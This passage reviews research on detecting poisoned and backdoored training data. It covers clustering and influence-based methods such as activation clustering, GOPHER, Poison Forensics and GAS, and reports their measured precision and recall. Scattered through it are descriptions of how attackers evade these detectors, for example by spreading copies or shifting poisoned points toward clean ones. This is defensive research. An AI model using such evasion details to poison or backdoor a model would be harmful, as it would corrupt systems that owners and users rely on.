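Some methods that cluster gradients would miss copies. Han and colleagues describe EPIC, a defence that clusters examples by gradient during training and drops isolated ones. Copies with the same features and label have identical gradients, so they are never isolated from one another.

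A defender can also use InfEmbed to trace the model's mistakes back to the training data. Wang and colleagues added a visible mark to all the training x-rays from one age group, then trained a model to estimate bone age. In the unmarked test data, the cluster with the worst errors came from that age group. About 80% of the training examples that most increased the loss on that cluster carried the mark.

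In tests on 1,235 models trained on deliberately flawed data, the method also found the affected test examples more precisely than the previous best method in eight of nine settings. The exception involved mislabelled medical time series. Wang and colleagues note that the test data must contain the kind of error the user wants to find, which for a backdoor means inputs with the trigger.

### Activation clustering

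A defender can also look at how a neural network represents its training data, without estimating influence. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network assigns the attacker's label to poisoned and honest examples for different reasons. When a stop sign carries a trigger and the label "speed limit", the network responds to the stop sign and the trigger, whereas for an honest example it responds to the features of a speed limit sign.

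The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for each training example. The defender then separates the examples by label, reduces their activations to ten dimensions, and uses k-means to split each label's examples into two clusters.

Accuracy depended far more on the feature space than on the algorithm. When 10% of the MNIST data was poisoned, this procedure distinguished poisoned images from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, while the same procedure on the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. Raw pixels worked better when a third of the data was poisoned, but were still well behind, at 90.8%.

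The method also worked when the clean examples in a class varied widely. Chen and colleagues combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s. The two clusters still separated poisoned from clean data with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that the network didn't have to learn the differences between 7s, 8s and 9s, because they all had the same label, but did have to distinguish that class from the digits used as poison.

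Because k-means with two clusters divides even a clean class in two, the defender still has to decide which clusters are poisoned. Chen and colleagues tested three rules:

- Flag a cluster that is much smaller than the other. Clean classes never split more unevenly than 70/30, but one class with 30% poison split 71/29.
- Flag the smaller cluster if the two are well separated, according to a standard measure called the silhouette score. The scores of poisoned and clean classes overlapped slightly.
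- Retrain without the suspect cluster and use the new model to classify it. Flag the cluster if more of its examples receive some other single label than receive their own.

The third rule was the most reliable and identified every cluster correctly. Like the check at the end of the influence method, it involves retraining without a cluster, but Chen and colleagues look at the predictions for the removed examples, while a defender using influence looks at the change in a target function on held-out data.

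Activation clustering is weak against anchoring attacks, which add copies of a target point with a different label. A network's activations depend only on the features, so a copy and its target always have identical activations. Separating the data by label keeps the two apart, but clustering can then isolate the copies only if they also differ from honest examples with their new label. Logistic regression has no hidden layer, so the defender can only cluster the original features.

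*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applies the method to models that write code, again with two clusters, and also tries an algorithm that builds clusters by merging smaller ones. SPECTRE, another defence that Han and colleagues describe, rescales the representations before clustering to emphasise the directions in which poisoned and clean data differ.

### The number of clusters

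Two clusters per label can be far too few. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested defences on a system that recognises spoken commands. The attacker added a quiet clap to 10% of the recordings in the largest class and labelled them "left". Activation clustering removed only 4% of the poisoned recordings, along with 24% of the clean ones. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that a sound laid over speech may be harder to detect this way than a patch that replaces a few pixels.

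Their own defence uses many more clusters and does not estimate influence. They train a model without labels to represent the recordings, run k-means on the representations, and keep only the recordings that have the most common label in their cluster.

They tried between 12 and 10,000 clusters. With few clusters, the filter removed more of the poison but also more clean data, because recordings of different words ended up in the same cluster and the filter removed those in the minority. The percentages of poison and clean data removed both fell as the number of clusters rose, then levelled off at around 1,000 clusters, with an average of about 86 recordings in each. At that setting, the filter removed more than 99.5% of the poison and 7.4% of the clean data, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.75% to 1.72%.

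The vote fails if the poison dominates the clusters it falls into. When the clap was five times louder, a version of the defence with a second round of clustering removed only 0.02% of the poison, probably because the recordings with loud claps formed separate clusters. An anchoring attacker could cause the same failure. In the 880-person example, 44 clusters would contain an average of 20 people, and 56 copies of one person would easily outvote the clean points in their cluster.

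Ranking clusters by influence does not depend on which label has the majority, so choosing the number of clusters involves a different trade-off. With too few clusters, the influences of poisoned and clean points cancel, and the defender has to inspect a large share of the data. If clusters are equal in size, the top two contain 40% of the data when there are five clusters and 4% when there are 50. With too many clusters, the poison may be scattered, and removing any one cluster changes little because the rest of the poison remains. Exact copies stay together regardless of the number of clusters, but an attacker can shift each copy slightly so that a fine clustering separates them.

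Standard methods for choosing k, the number of clusters, may not find the value that isolates the poisoned points. For Gaussian mixtures, for example, scikit-learn offers the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. It therefore favours the number of clusters that best describes the features, regardless of which points are poisoned.

Wang and colleagues have the user specify what a suspicious cluster looks like, such as at least 25 test examples with an accuracy of at most 40%, instead of fixing the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm then keeps dividing clusters until one qualifies or the pieces become too small. A defender could similarly divide any cluster whose influence scores vary widely, which would break up the mixed cluster in the earlier example.

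Clustering can fail at any setting when there are few poisoned points. Lin and colleagues tested SCAn, a detector that clusters a network's internal features, on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images of one kind and, separately, 50 of another. In both cases it flagged many clean images and had very low precision. It began to work well only with 300 poisoned images of the first kind or 104 of the second.

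Defenders who know where their data came from can group it by source instead. Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 Amazon reviewers into 300 groups by time and placed poisoned reviews in two of the groups. Their subset method looked for suspicious groups first, then for suspicious reviewers within them. With 1,500 trained models, it reached a precision of nearly 100% and a recall of 60%, whereas without the groups it had found nothing after training that many models. Making poisoned points resemble ordinary ones does not help an attacker evade this kind of grouping, but spreading them across many sources might.

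## Ranking the clusters, and the tests on anchoring attacks

After clustering the data and estimating each cluster's influence, the defender ranks the clusters and inspects the most harmful first. Pradhan and colleagues tested this ranking on non-random anchoring attacks, in which the attacker places oppositely labelled copies on the most popular clean points. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, used influence to remove individual points, without clustering, and tested this on both random and non-random anchoring.

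### The procedure from start to finish

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train the model | The full training set, including any poison | The parameters θ* |
| 2. Choose a target function | Held-out data and a guess at the attacker's aim | A number that measures harm, such as the gap between two groups' average predicted probabilities |
| 3. Cluster the training data | The features, and possibly the labels | A cluster number for each point |
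| 4. Estimate each cluster's influence | θ*, the gradients, the Hessian, the target function and the clusters | The estimated fall in harm if the defender removed the cluster |
| 5. Rank the clusters | The estimates and the cluster sizes | A list with the most harmful cluster first |
| 6. Inspect from the top | The points in each cluster | A decision to remove, keep or split the cluster |
| 7. Retrain | The training set without the removed points | A new model |
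| 8. Check | Both models, fresh held-out data, and a third model trained without an equal number of random points | The actual change in harm and in accuracy |

The direction of the ranking in step 5 depends on the sign convention for influence, and a defender who confuses the two conventions would inspect the most helpful data first. Pradhan and colleagues define influence as the effect of giving a group more weight, so the most harmful clusters have the highest values and come first in decreasing order. Chhabra and colleagues define it as the effect of removing a point, so the most harmful points have the most negative values and come first in increasing order.

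Steps 4 and 8 should use different held-out data. A cluster can rank high partly because of quirks in the data the defender used to score it, and that part of the estimated benefit will not show up in new data. Chhabra and colleagues score points on a validation set and report results on a separate test set, whereas GOPHER uses the same test data for the estimate and the check.

After retraining, the defender should return to step 4 instead of continuing down the old list, because removing some of the poison can make the rest easier to detect. In the earlier simplified calculation, the gradient at each of 56 copies was −x/57. If the defender removes 40 of them and retrains, the gradient at each of the remaining 16 is −x/17, more than three times as large.

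### GOPHER's measure of responsibility

Pradhan and colleagues built GOPHER to find the parts of a training set that make a model unfair. It describes each part with a readable pattern, such as "gender = female and age < 45", and scores the pattern by its causal responsibility:

R(S) = [F(θ*) − F(θ without S)] / F(θ*)

Here S is the set of training points that match the pattern, F is the model's bias on test data, and "θ without S" means the parameters after retraining on the other points. GOPHER estimates the numerator with influence functions to avoid retraining for every pattern.

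Suppose removing S lowers a model's statistical parity difference from 0.35 to 0.15. The responsibility of S is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. If removing a second set lowers the difference from 0.35 to −0.10, that set's responsibility is about 1.29, even though Pradhan and colleagues state that responsibility is always below 1. They count a set as a root cause of bias only if the bias stays at zero or above after its removal, so the second set would not qualify. A defender who ranked clusters by responsibility alone would still rank the second set first.

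F(θ*) is the same for every set, so ranking by responsibility gives the same order as ranking by the estimated fall in bias. GOPHER instead ranks its patterns by interestingness, which is responsibility divided by the share of the training data that matches the pattern. A set with a responsibility of 0.57 and 10% of the data scores 5.7, while a set with a responsibility of 0.80 and 40% of the data scores 2. In the poisoning test, however, Pradhan and colleagues ranked the clusters by estimated influence and do not mention any adjustment for size.

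GOPHER's patterns would be poorly suited to finding copies. A pattern's conditions refer only to features, not the label, so an exact copy and its clean target always match the same patterns. The search also drops any pattern that covers less than a minimum share of the data, which was 5% in the main experiments. In the earlier example with 880 people, the smaller group of 24 copies is only 2.7% of the data, so GOPHER would discard a pattern that matched just those copies and their target.

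### The poisoning test

Pradhan and colleagues injected poisoned points into training data using non-random anchoring attacks. LocalOutlierFactor detected none of them, which the researchers attribute to the poisoned points being distributed similarly to the original data. They then clustered the data with k-means or Gaussian mixtures and ranked the clusters in decreasing order of estimated second-order influence. The top two clusters contained almost 70% of the poisoned points.

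The paper describes the test in a single paragraph, which omits:

- the dataset, and the demographic groups that the attack set apart;
- the poisoned fraction;
- the number of clusters and their sizes;
- whether the 70% came from k-means, Gaussian mixtures or both;
- the target function;
- the precision, or the number of clean points in the top two clusters;
- the number of runs, and how much the result varied between them.

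Other parts of the paper suggest some of the answers. Logistic regression is the default model, and statistical parity is the default measure of bias. German Credit is the most likely dataset, because only it appears in both the GOPHER experiments and those of Mehrabi and colleagues. The demographic groups would still be uncertain, since Pradhan and colleagues divide German Credit by age and Mehrabi and colleagues by gender.

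*Generating Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging using Gopher* (Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper about the software, covers the same three datasets and types of model as the main paper but not the poisoning test, so it does not fill these gaps. The project's web page, *Gopher* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues), links to the code and summarises the search for patterns, but does not describe the test either.

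The test does not show how much the second-order estimate contributed, because Pradhan and colleagues do not report how the clusters would have ranked by first-order influence, by size or at random. The comparison with LocalOutlierFactor (LOF) may also be uneven, since an outlier detector typically flags a small share of the data, while two clusters can contain a large share. A fairer test would have both methods flag the same number of points, for example 200 points from the top clusters and the 200 points with the highest LOF scores.

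Pradhan and colleagues call the results promising and leave a detailed study to future work. Pradhan's CV from June 2026 lists no later paper on detecting poisoned data (Pradhan, 2026). It does list a 2024–2025 master's project by Athreyan Mohana, "Ranked Cluster Influence: A Defense against Adversarial Labeling Attacks on Fairness", with Pradhan on the committee. Judging by the title, the method seems very similar, but the CV includes no results.

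### Why the size of the top clusters matters

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training points are poisoned and the top two clusters contain 70 of them, for a recall of 70%. The table shows what happens if the defender deletes both clusters.

| Points in the top two clusters | Poisoned points expected by chance | Precision | Clean points lost | Poisoned share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 87.5% | 10 | 3.3% |
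| 200 | 20 | 35.0% | 130 | 3.8% |
| 600 | 60 | 11.7% | 530 | 7.5% |
| 700 | 70 | 10.0% | 630 | 10.0% |

With 200 points in the two clusters, the defender finds 3.5 times as much poison as in a random sample of the same size and loses about a seventh of the clean data. With 600 points, the recall is the same, but the precision of 11.7% is barely above the 10% expected by chance, and the defender loses more than half of the clean data.

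The precision therefore depends heavily on the number of clusters. It is 17.5% with five equal clusters and 10.5% with three. Real clusters are rarely equal in size, and ranking by total influence tends to favour large ones.

A defender can limit this problem by capping the size of the clusters. The GOPHER software already does this for patterns. Zhu and colleagues let the user set a maximum share of the data as well as a minimum, because very large sets tend to contribute little per person. Their demonstration uses bounds of 5% and 15%. With a maximum of 15% per cluster, the top two clusters could contain at most 300 of the 1,000 points, so if 70 of those were poisoned, precision would be at least 23%.

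### Why copies suit clustering

Anchoring attacks may be unusually easy to find by clustering. This is an inference from the attack's design, and neither Pradhan and colleagues nor Chhabra and colleagues tested it. The attacker copies one target in each of the two demographic groups, so exact copies normally fall into at most two clusters, however many copies there are.

Recall can take only a few values because the copies are in two groups. In the 800-person example, the attacker adds 56 copies of one target and 24 of the other, so the top clusters can contain 0%, 30%, 70% or 100% of the poison. Chan and Tong describe a slightly different rule, in which the attacker chooses the number of copies to preserve the original proportions of the two labels. In this example, their rule swaps the labels of the two groups but leaves the sizes at 56 and 24.

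GOPHER's figure of almost 70% could therefore mean that the ranking found one group and missed the other. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 people are good risks, so the larger group would contain about 70% of the poison under either rule. The paper's description fits this explanation but does not confirm it. The figure could have another cause, especially if the poisoned points were near their targets instead of exactly on them.

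If the poison was in two lumps, even a random ranking could have produced this result fairly often. With k clusters, it would put the larger lump in one of the top two places with probability 2/k, which is 40% for five clusters and 4% for 50. A reader needs the number of clusters to tell whether the result was surprising. Repeating the test with different target points and different starting positions for k-means would also help.

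In Chan and Tong's Proportional Fairness Attack, the top two clusters might contain only a small part of the poison, because the attacker copies many people.

### Trimming single points

In the most similar additional test, Chhabra and colleagues tried to improve a trained classifier by removing harmful training data. Their target function is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities on a validation set.

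Their trimming algorithm works as follows.

1. Train the classifier and estimate how removing each training point would change the target function.
2. Sort the points so that those whose removal should reduce the gap most come first.
3. Remove points from the top of the list until either the budget runs out or no remaining point has a negative score.
4. Retrain on the remaining data.

The algorithm has no clustering step and uses the first-order estimate for single points. Chhabra and colleagues checked these estimates on a synthetic dataset of 150 training points by retraining the model 125 times, each time leaving out a different point. The estimated and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.99 for fairness, loss, and robustness to altered inputs. This supports the estimates for single points, but the algorithm removes many points at once.

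A defender cannot use the stopping rule in step 3 to determine whether the data are poisoned. First-order scores add up to zero in a fully trained model with no penalty on its parameters, so even a clean dataset will have some points with negative scores unless every score is zero. With a large enough budget, the algorithm would remove all the points with negative scores.

For the poisoning test, Chhabra and colleagues used the original implementations of random and non-random anchoring on the three datasets from Mehrabi and colleagues. The attacker's budget was 10% of the training samples, and the defender could remove up to 10%. The table lists the signed gap in favourable predictions, then accuracy.

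| Training data | German Credit | COMPAS | Drug Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.117 / 0.670 | −0.281 / 0.652 | 0.371 / 0.668 |
| Random anchoring | −0.029 / 0.655 | −0.060 / 0.630 | 0.225 / 0.657 |
| Random anchoring, then trimming | 0.000 / 0.650 | −0.082 / 0.643 | 0.090 / 0.616 |
| Non-random anchoring | 0.268 / 0.665 | 0.168 / 0.652 | 0.501 / 0.665 |
| Non-random anchoring, then trimming | 0.005 / 0.650 | 0.048 / 0.654 | 0.142 / 0.657 |

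Trimming worked best against non-random anchoring, the attack that Pradhan and colleagues also used. It reduced the gap from 0.268 to 0.005 on German Credit, from 0.168 to 0.048 on COMPAS and from 0.501 to 0.142 on Drug Consumption, while accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Chhabra and colleagues say their method may be the first defence against such attacks.

The results for random anchoring are harder to interpret, because the attack made the gap smaller on all three datasets. On COMPAS, it moved the gap from −0.281 to −0.060. An attack that pushes predictions in favour of one group can offset an existing bias towards the other. Trimming then widened the COMPAS gap slightly, to −0.082, although Chhabra and colleagues say trimming improved fairness compared with both before and after the attacks. On Drug Consumption, trimming narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy by 4.1 percentage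 points.

The choice of target function may explain part of this. On COMPAS and Drug Consumption, the random anchoring poison as a whole had moved the measured gap towards zero without crossing it. A defender who scored points by their effect on that gap would therefore tend to rate the poison as helpful and keep it.

The non-random results also do not show that trimming found the poison. Removing all the poisoned points and no others would have returned the retrained model to the values in the first row, but all six trimmed models had smaller gaps than the corresponding model before the attack. On Drug Consumption, for example, the gap was 0.371 before the attack and 0.142 after non-random anchoring and trimming. The algorithm probably removed clean points that contributed to the original gap, and the number of poisoned points it removed cannot be determined from the published figures.

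Trimming can narrow the gap even without an attack. In a separate experiment on four datasets without added poison, Chhabra and colleagues found that trimming up to 5% of the training data greatly improved fairness, while removing random points did not. The poisoning test would be easier to interpret if the algorithm had also trimmed 10% of the clean German Credit, COMPAS and Drug Consumption data.

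Chhabra and colleagues say they aim for the best performance on the test set, "not to discover poisoned samples", since the defender does not know how many there are. That aim suits a defender who only wants a fairer model, but one who wants to trace the attack or preserve the clean data also needs precision and recall. Pradhan and colleagues report the recall of their top two clusters but not the fairness of the model after removing them, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

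A poor model can also have a very small gap. Pradhan and colleagues point out that removing all the training data would leave a perfectly unbiased classifier that makes random guesses. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction also has a gap of zero. On German Credit, both trimmed models had an accuracy of 65.0% and almost no gap, which could mean that they were making nearly the same prediction for everyone. Reporting how many people in each group received a favourable prediction would show whether they were.

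### What clustering could add

Exact copies with the same label have identical gradients and therefore identical scores, so sorting single points by score keeps the copies together without any clustering. However, the group may be far down the list. In the simplified calculation with 56 copies, the estimated influence of each copy was only 1/56 as large as that of its honest target. If enough clean people have scores more negative than a single copy's, trimming will use up its budget on them before reaching the poison.

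A cluster's total would add up the copies' small scores and could put the cluster near the top, provided it contained few clean points with opposing effects. Neither paper compares the two approaches on the same poisoned data. Such a comparison would need to give both methods the same budget and count the poisoned points each removed.

Chhabra and colleagues present a second algorithm that a defender could use to form groups. It trains a regression tree to predict each point's influence from its features and label. The tree repeatedly splits the data with simple rules, and each final group, or leaf, contains points with similar estimated influence. A leaf is about as easy to read as one of GOPHER's patterns, but because the label is one of the inputs, the tree can separate a copy from its target. It could also isolate a group of copies among clean people with the same label if the copies'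 influence was different enough. Chhabra and colleagues used the trees to explain which kinds of data help or harm a model, and did not test them for finding poison.

The experiment on noisy labels again shows that a model can improve while most of the bad data remains. The training data arrived in ten batches, each with a third of its labels flipped, and the algorithm could remove up to 10% of each batch. Accuracy improved on three of the four datasets, for both logistic regression and a support vector machine. Even if every removed point had a flipped label, about 26% of the remaining labels would still have been wrong.

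## Influence-based detectors tested on neural networks

The tests on anchoring attacks used small tables of personal data. Researchers have tested other influence-based detectors on neural networks, mainly against backdoors and targeted attacks. Two of these detectors judge groups of points, as cluster ranking does, while the rest score points one at a time. None of the studies included an anchoring attack, but a detector's design often shows how it would treat copied points.

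### Poison Forensics

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for investigating an attack after it has succeeded. The defender has the model, the training data and one input that the model misclassified, such as a photo of a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. The defender does not need to know the type of attack or the number of poisoned points, although Shan and colleagues assume the attacker poisons at most half of the data.

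The search works by elimination:

1. For each training point, compute the gradient that would move the model towards giving every class the same probability on that point. Use only the parameters of the network's last layer.
2. Run k-means on these gradients with two clusters.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune the model so that it gives every class the same probability on the cluster's points but still fits the rest of the training data. This is a fast substitute for retraining without the cluster.
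4. Measure the new model's loss on the misclassified input, treating the wrong label as correct. If the loss has not risen, discard the cluster as innocent.
5. Repeat from step 2 on the points that are left. Stop when neither cluster passes the test for innocence, and treat the remaining points as suspects.

For one backdoor on CIFAR-10, the loss on the misclassified input was 0.09 in the original model. Removing a clean cluster lowered it to 0.02, while removing a poisoned one raised it to 6.91. With differences this large, the defender does not need a precise estimate of each cluster's effect.

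Removing clean data can lower the loss on the attacker's inputs because poison then makes up a larger share of what remains. For an idealised model, Shan and colleagues prove that if removing a cluster does not raise the average loss on these inputs, the poisoned share of the data has not fallen. A cluster of clean and poisoned points could therefore pass the test if it contained proportionally less poison than the full dataset. They report that the discarded clusters contained only clean points in practice, but recall was below 100%, so a few poisoned points must have been among them.

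The tests covered six attacks in nine combinations of attack and dataset. The smallest dataset had 762 photos of faces and the largest had 2.6 million. For each combination, Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 misclassified inputs. Average precision ranged from 98.4% to 99.8%, and recall from 96.8% to 99.9%.

Ordinary influence functions, which scored points one at a time, had less than 69% precision and recall on the CIFAR-10 backdoor. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, the influence calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors, while Poison Forensics took less than two and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

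The few poisoned points that the search missed had little effect on the model. In one attack, the trigger was a real pair of glasses, and the search found 97.1% of the poisoned photos. Removing only the missed photos lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points for the same number of poisoned photos chosen at random.

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the tool worked. In one test, the attacker moved poisoned face images closer to clean ones in the space used for clustering. This reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, and the tool still had 95.9% precision and 96.7% recall. When the attacker moved the images closer still, the attack failed completely. Another attacker tried to split the poison into two distant groups but could move them only a limited distance apart, probably because both had the same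 trigger and goal.

An attacker might try to frame an innocent data supplier by designing a misclassified input that the tool would blame on them. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

A poisoned point that exactly copies a clean target has the same gradient as the target, because the gradient in step 1 depends on a point's features and the trained model but not on the point's own label. The two points therefore stay in the same cluster, as they do when a defender clusters on features alone. In an anchoring attack, the final suspects could include the honest target and other honest people with similar features.

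### The influence graph

Poison Forensics evaluates a group by its effect on one misclassified input. Earlier, in *A General Framework for Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021), Sun, Li and colleagues looked for training points that strongly affect one another. They reasoned that poisoned examples all link the same kind of trigger to the same label, so removing one should make the model less confident about the others.

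For training points a and b, they calculate

I(a, b) = −∇P_b(θ*) · H⁻¹∇L(a, θ*)

Here P_b is the probability the model gives to b's label. A positive value means increasing a's weight would make the model more confident in that label. Sun and colleagues average I(a, b) and I(b, a) to get one score for each pair. For text, they calculate the effect on each word of the second example and keep the largest.

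The defender then searches for the group with the highest average pair score. Without a fixed size, the best group would always be the single highest-scoring pair, so the defender has to specify the number of poisoned points. Sun and colleagues assume the defender knows this number, and suggest tuning it on development data if the defender doesn't.

Finding the exact best group would take too long, so the paper tests two shortcuts. The greedy search starts with the strongest pair and adds one point at a time. The agglomerative search starts with every point separate and repeatedly merges the two groups that would have the highest average score together. The agglomerative search gave better results in every test.

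The table shows how often attacks still succeeded after the defender removed the suspected points and retrained the model. The poisoned share was 5% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences.

| Attack | No defence | Best rival defence | Influence graph, agglomerative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small coloured shape | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, existing image feature as trigger | 93.4% | 82.6% | 41.1% |
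| CIFAR-10, different trigger for each image | 93.4% | 84.3% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, blend of two images | 93.4% | 75.5% | 34.7% |
| SST-2, inserted nonsense word | 98.6% | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| SST-2, word replaced by a synonym | 98.4% | 68.1% | 16.7% |
| SST-2, sentence rewritten to a set structure | 97.7% | 77.3% | 14.6% |

The method did much better than competing methods against subtle triggers, but the harder image attacks still succeeded at least a third of the time. Sun and colleagues do not report precision or recall. In the image tests, they removed 1.5 times as many points as the attacker had poisoned, so precision could not exceed 67% even if they removed every poisoned point.

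The search is also slow. A dataset of 50,000 points has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the search time grows with the cube of the number of points if the fraction of points that are poisoned stays the same. Sun and colleagues call this the method's main limitation.

Anchoring copies would probably have low pair scores, even though they reinforce one another. In logistic regression, the score for two identical points with the same label is proportional to p(1 − p)², where p is the probability of their label. In the simplified calculation with 56 copies, p is 56/57, so p(1 − p)² is about 0.0003. For two identical clean people with p = 0.5, it is 0.125, about 400 times as large. Unless the copies' features made up the difference, the search would select a group of borderline clean people instead.

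### Renormalised influence

Poisoned points reinforce one another, so the model often fits them well, and their small gradients lower their individual influence scores. This problem affects many influence estimates. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call it the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*.

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this with a deliberately easy task. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The classifiers then labelled every zero in the test set as an aeroplane. A good influence estimate for a random test zero should have ranked the 150 training zeros first.

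Each ranking's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.015 for a random one. Ordinary influence functions scored 0.029. The best existing method, TracInCP, scored 0.309. It compares the gradients of a training point and a test point at several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Early checkpoints help because the model has not yet fitted the poison, so the poison's gradients are still large.

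The proposed correction is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters. For influence functions, this raised the score from 0.029 to 0.215. For TracInCP, it raised the score to 0.977. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the corrected version of TracInCP gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS(z, z_test) = sum over checkpoints t of (η_t / b) · cos(angle between the gradients of z and z_test at t)

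Here η_t is the learning rate at checkpoint t and b is the number of points in each training batch. The formula does not use the Hessian, but the defender must have saved the checkpoints.

In the calculation with 56 copies, the copies' gradients point in the opposite direction to the honest target's. Dividing each gradient by its length makes them all length 1, so the copies outweigh the target by 56 to 1. Without this correction, the 56 copies together only just balance the target. The defender can use the corrected scores only for ranking, because they do not estimate the size of any change. The correction also gives full weight to honest people whom the model classifies confidently, so those with the same label and similar features would still rank close to the copies.

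A defender who does not know which prediction the attacker targeted can search for it with a procedure called FIT. The defender chooses test inputs to check and scores every training point against each one. An input is suspicious if it has unusually many very high scores compared with the other inputs. The defender then removes the training points with extreme scores for the most suspicious input, retrains the model, and repeats until its prediction for that input changes.

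Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the removal step with a known target on four published attacks. The table gives the results with GAS.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Success before removal | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in spoken digits | 1% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in CIFAR-10 images | 1.5% | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Targeted attack on film reviews | 0.07% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
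| Targeted attack on CIFAR-10 images | 0.2% | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The film review attack used 50 poisoned examples among more than 67,000 clean ones, and the defender removed nearly all the poisoned examples along with about 13 clean ones. Test accuracy hardly changed for any of the attacks. Success against the chosen target fell to zero every time, but this follows from the procedure, which stops only when the target's prediction changes. Better evidence that the removal worked is its effect on other inputs. After removal based on one target, the speech backdoor's success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

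Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested an attacker who tried to evade the method. They used the targeted image attack, which had been the hardest for GAS to detect, and the attacker minimised an approximate GAS score while also trying to change the target's label. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average rank in the list of suspicious inputs worsened from 1.16 to 1.28. The attacker was somewhat weakened, because the extra calculation needed so much memory that they had to reduce the number of poisoned points from 50 to 40 and use fewer substitute models.

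The defender could still correct the target's prediction every time, but removed 85% of the poison when the attacker wanted a deer classified as a frog and only 17.5% when the attacker wanted the reverse. Partial removal may be enough to repair the model, but in the second case a defender tracing the source of the poison would miss most of it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to fail when the poisoned points are too few to stand out, are so numerous that they are no longer outliers (10% of the data, in their example), or appear no more influential than clean points. An anchoring attack with a poisoned fraction of 0.1 is close to that 10%, since its poisoned points make up about 9.1% of the training set.

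*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), a paper on models that many devices train together, reports that GAS and Poison Forensics also perform worse in ordinary centralised training when the data are unbalanced.

### Δ-Influence

A defender who has found one affected test example can also check how the influence scores change when that example changes. This is the idea behind the method in Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*. The defender makes several altered versions of an affected test image, each with a random new label and a change such as blurring, rotation or a shift in colour. For training point i and altered version j, the defender calculates

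Δ(i, j) = influence of i on version j − influence of i on the original

In this calculation, a training point has positive influence if it supports the prediction. A poisoned point should support the original wrong prediction but not the altered versions, so its influence should fall sharply for all of them. Clean points show no consistent pattern. The defender flags a point if its influence falls by more than a chosen threshold for nearly all the altered versions.

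Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images. The frequency trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and BadNet is a visible patch in the corner. Witches' Brew is a targeted attack that slightly changes images but not their labels. The table compares Δ-Influence with ordinary influence scoring. Both use EK-FAC, an influence estimate based on a simplified Hessian. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

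| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | Ordinary influence | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.8% / 17.4% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 2.8% / 67.1% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 0.9% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 0.4% / 47.2% | 2.1% / 62.4% |
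| BadNet, CIFAR-100 | 350 | 3.2% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 96.9% |

When Li and colleagues retrained without the flagged images, the attack's success rate fell below 5% in all six cases. Ordinary influence and activation clustering each did the same in three cases. But most of the flagged images were clean. To catch 125 poisoned images with the frequency trigger on CIFAR-100, the defender had to remove about 4,300 images. Removing so many images did little harm when the model was retrained, but some faster ways of making a model forget the flagged images reduced its accuracy.

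On CIFAR-10, removing only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poison stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images were effective and that the method had found them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the flagged set had a precision of 3.3% and so also contained about 2,800 clean images, while the other set contained none. Removing those clean images alone would show whether they contributed to the result.

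More affected test images improve precision. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images with the BadNet attack. Precision was 49.0% with one affected test image, 66.7% with five and 67.2% with ten, and recall was 100% each time. For the frequency trigger, precision rose only from 25.8% with one image to 28.7% with ten.

Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the Witches' Brew attack still succeeded every time after the defender removed the points found this way, although the same approach worked on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues suggest that poisoned points depend on one another less than an affected test prediction depends on all of them together. If so, the influence graph is weaker for it, because it relies entirely on effects between training points.

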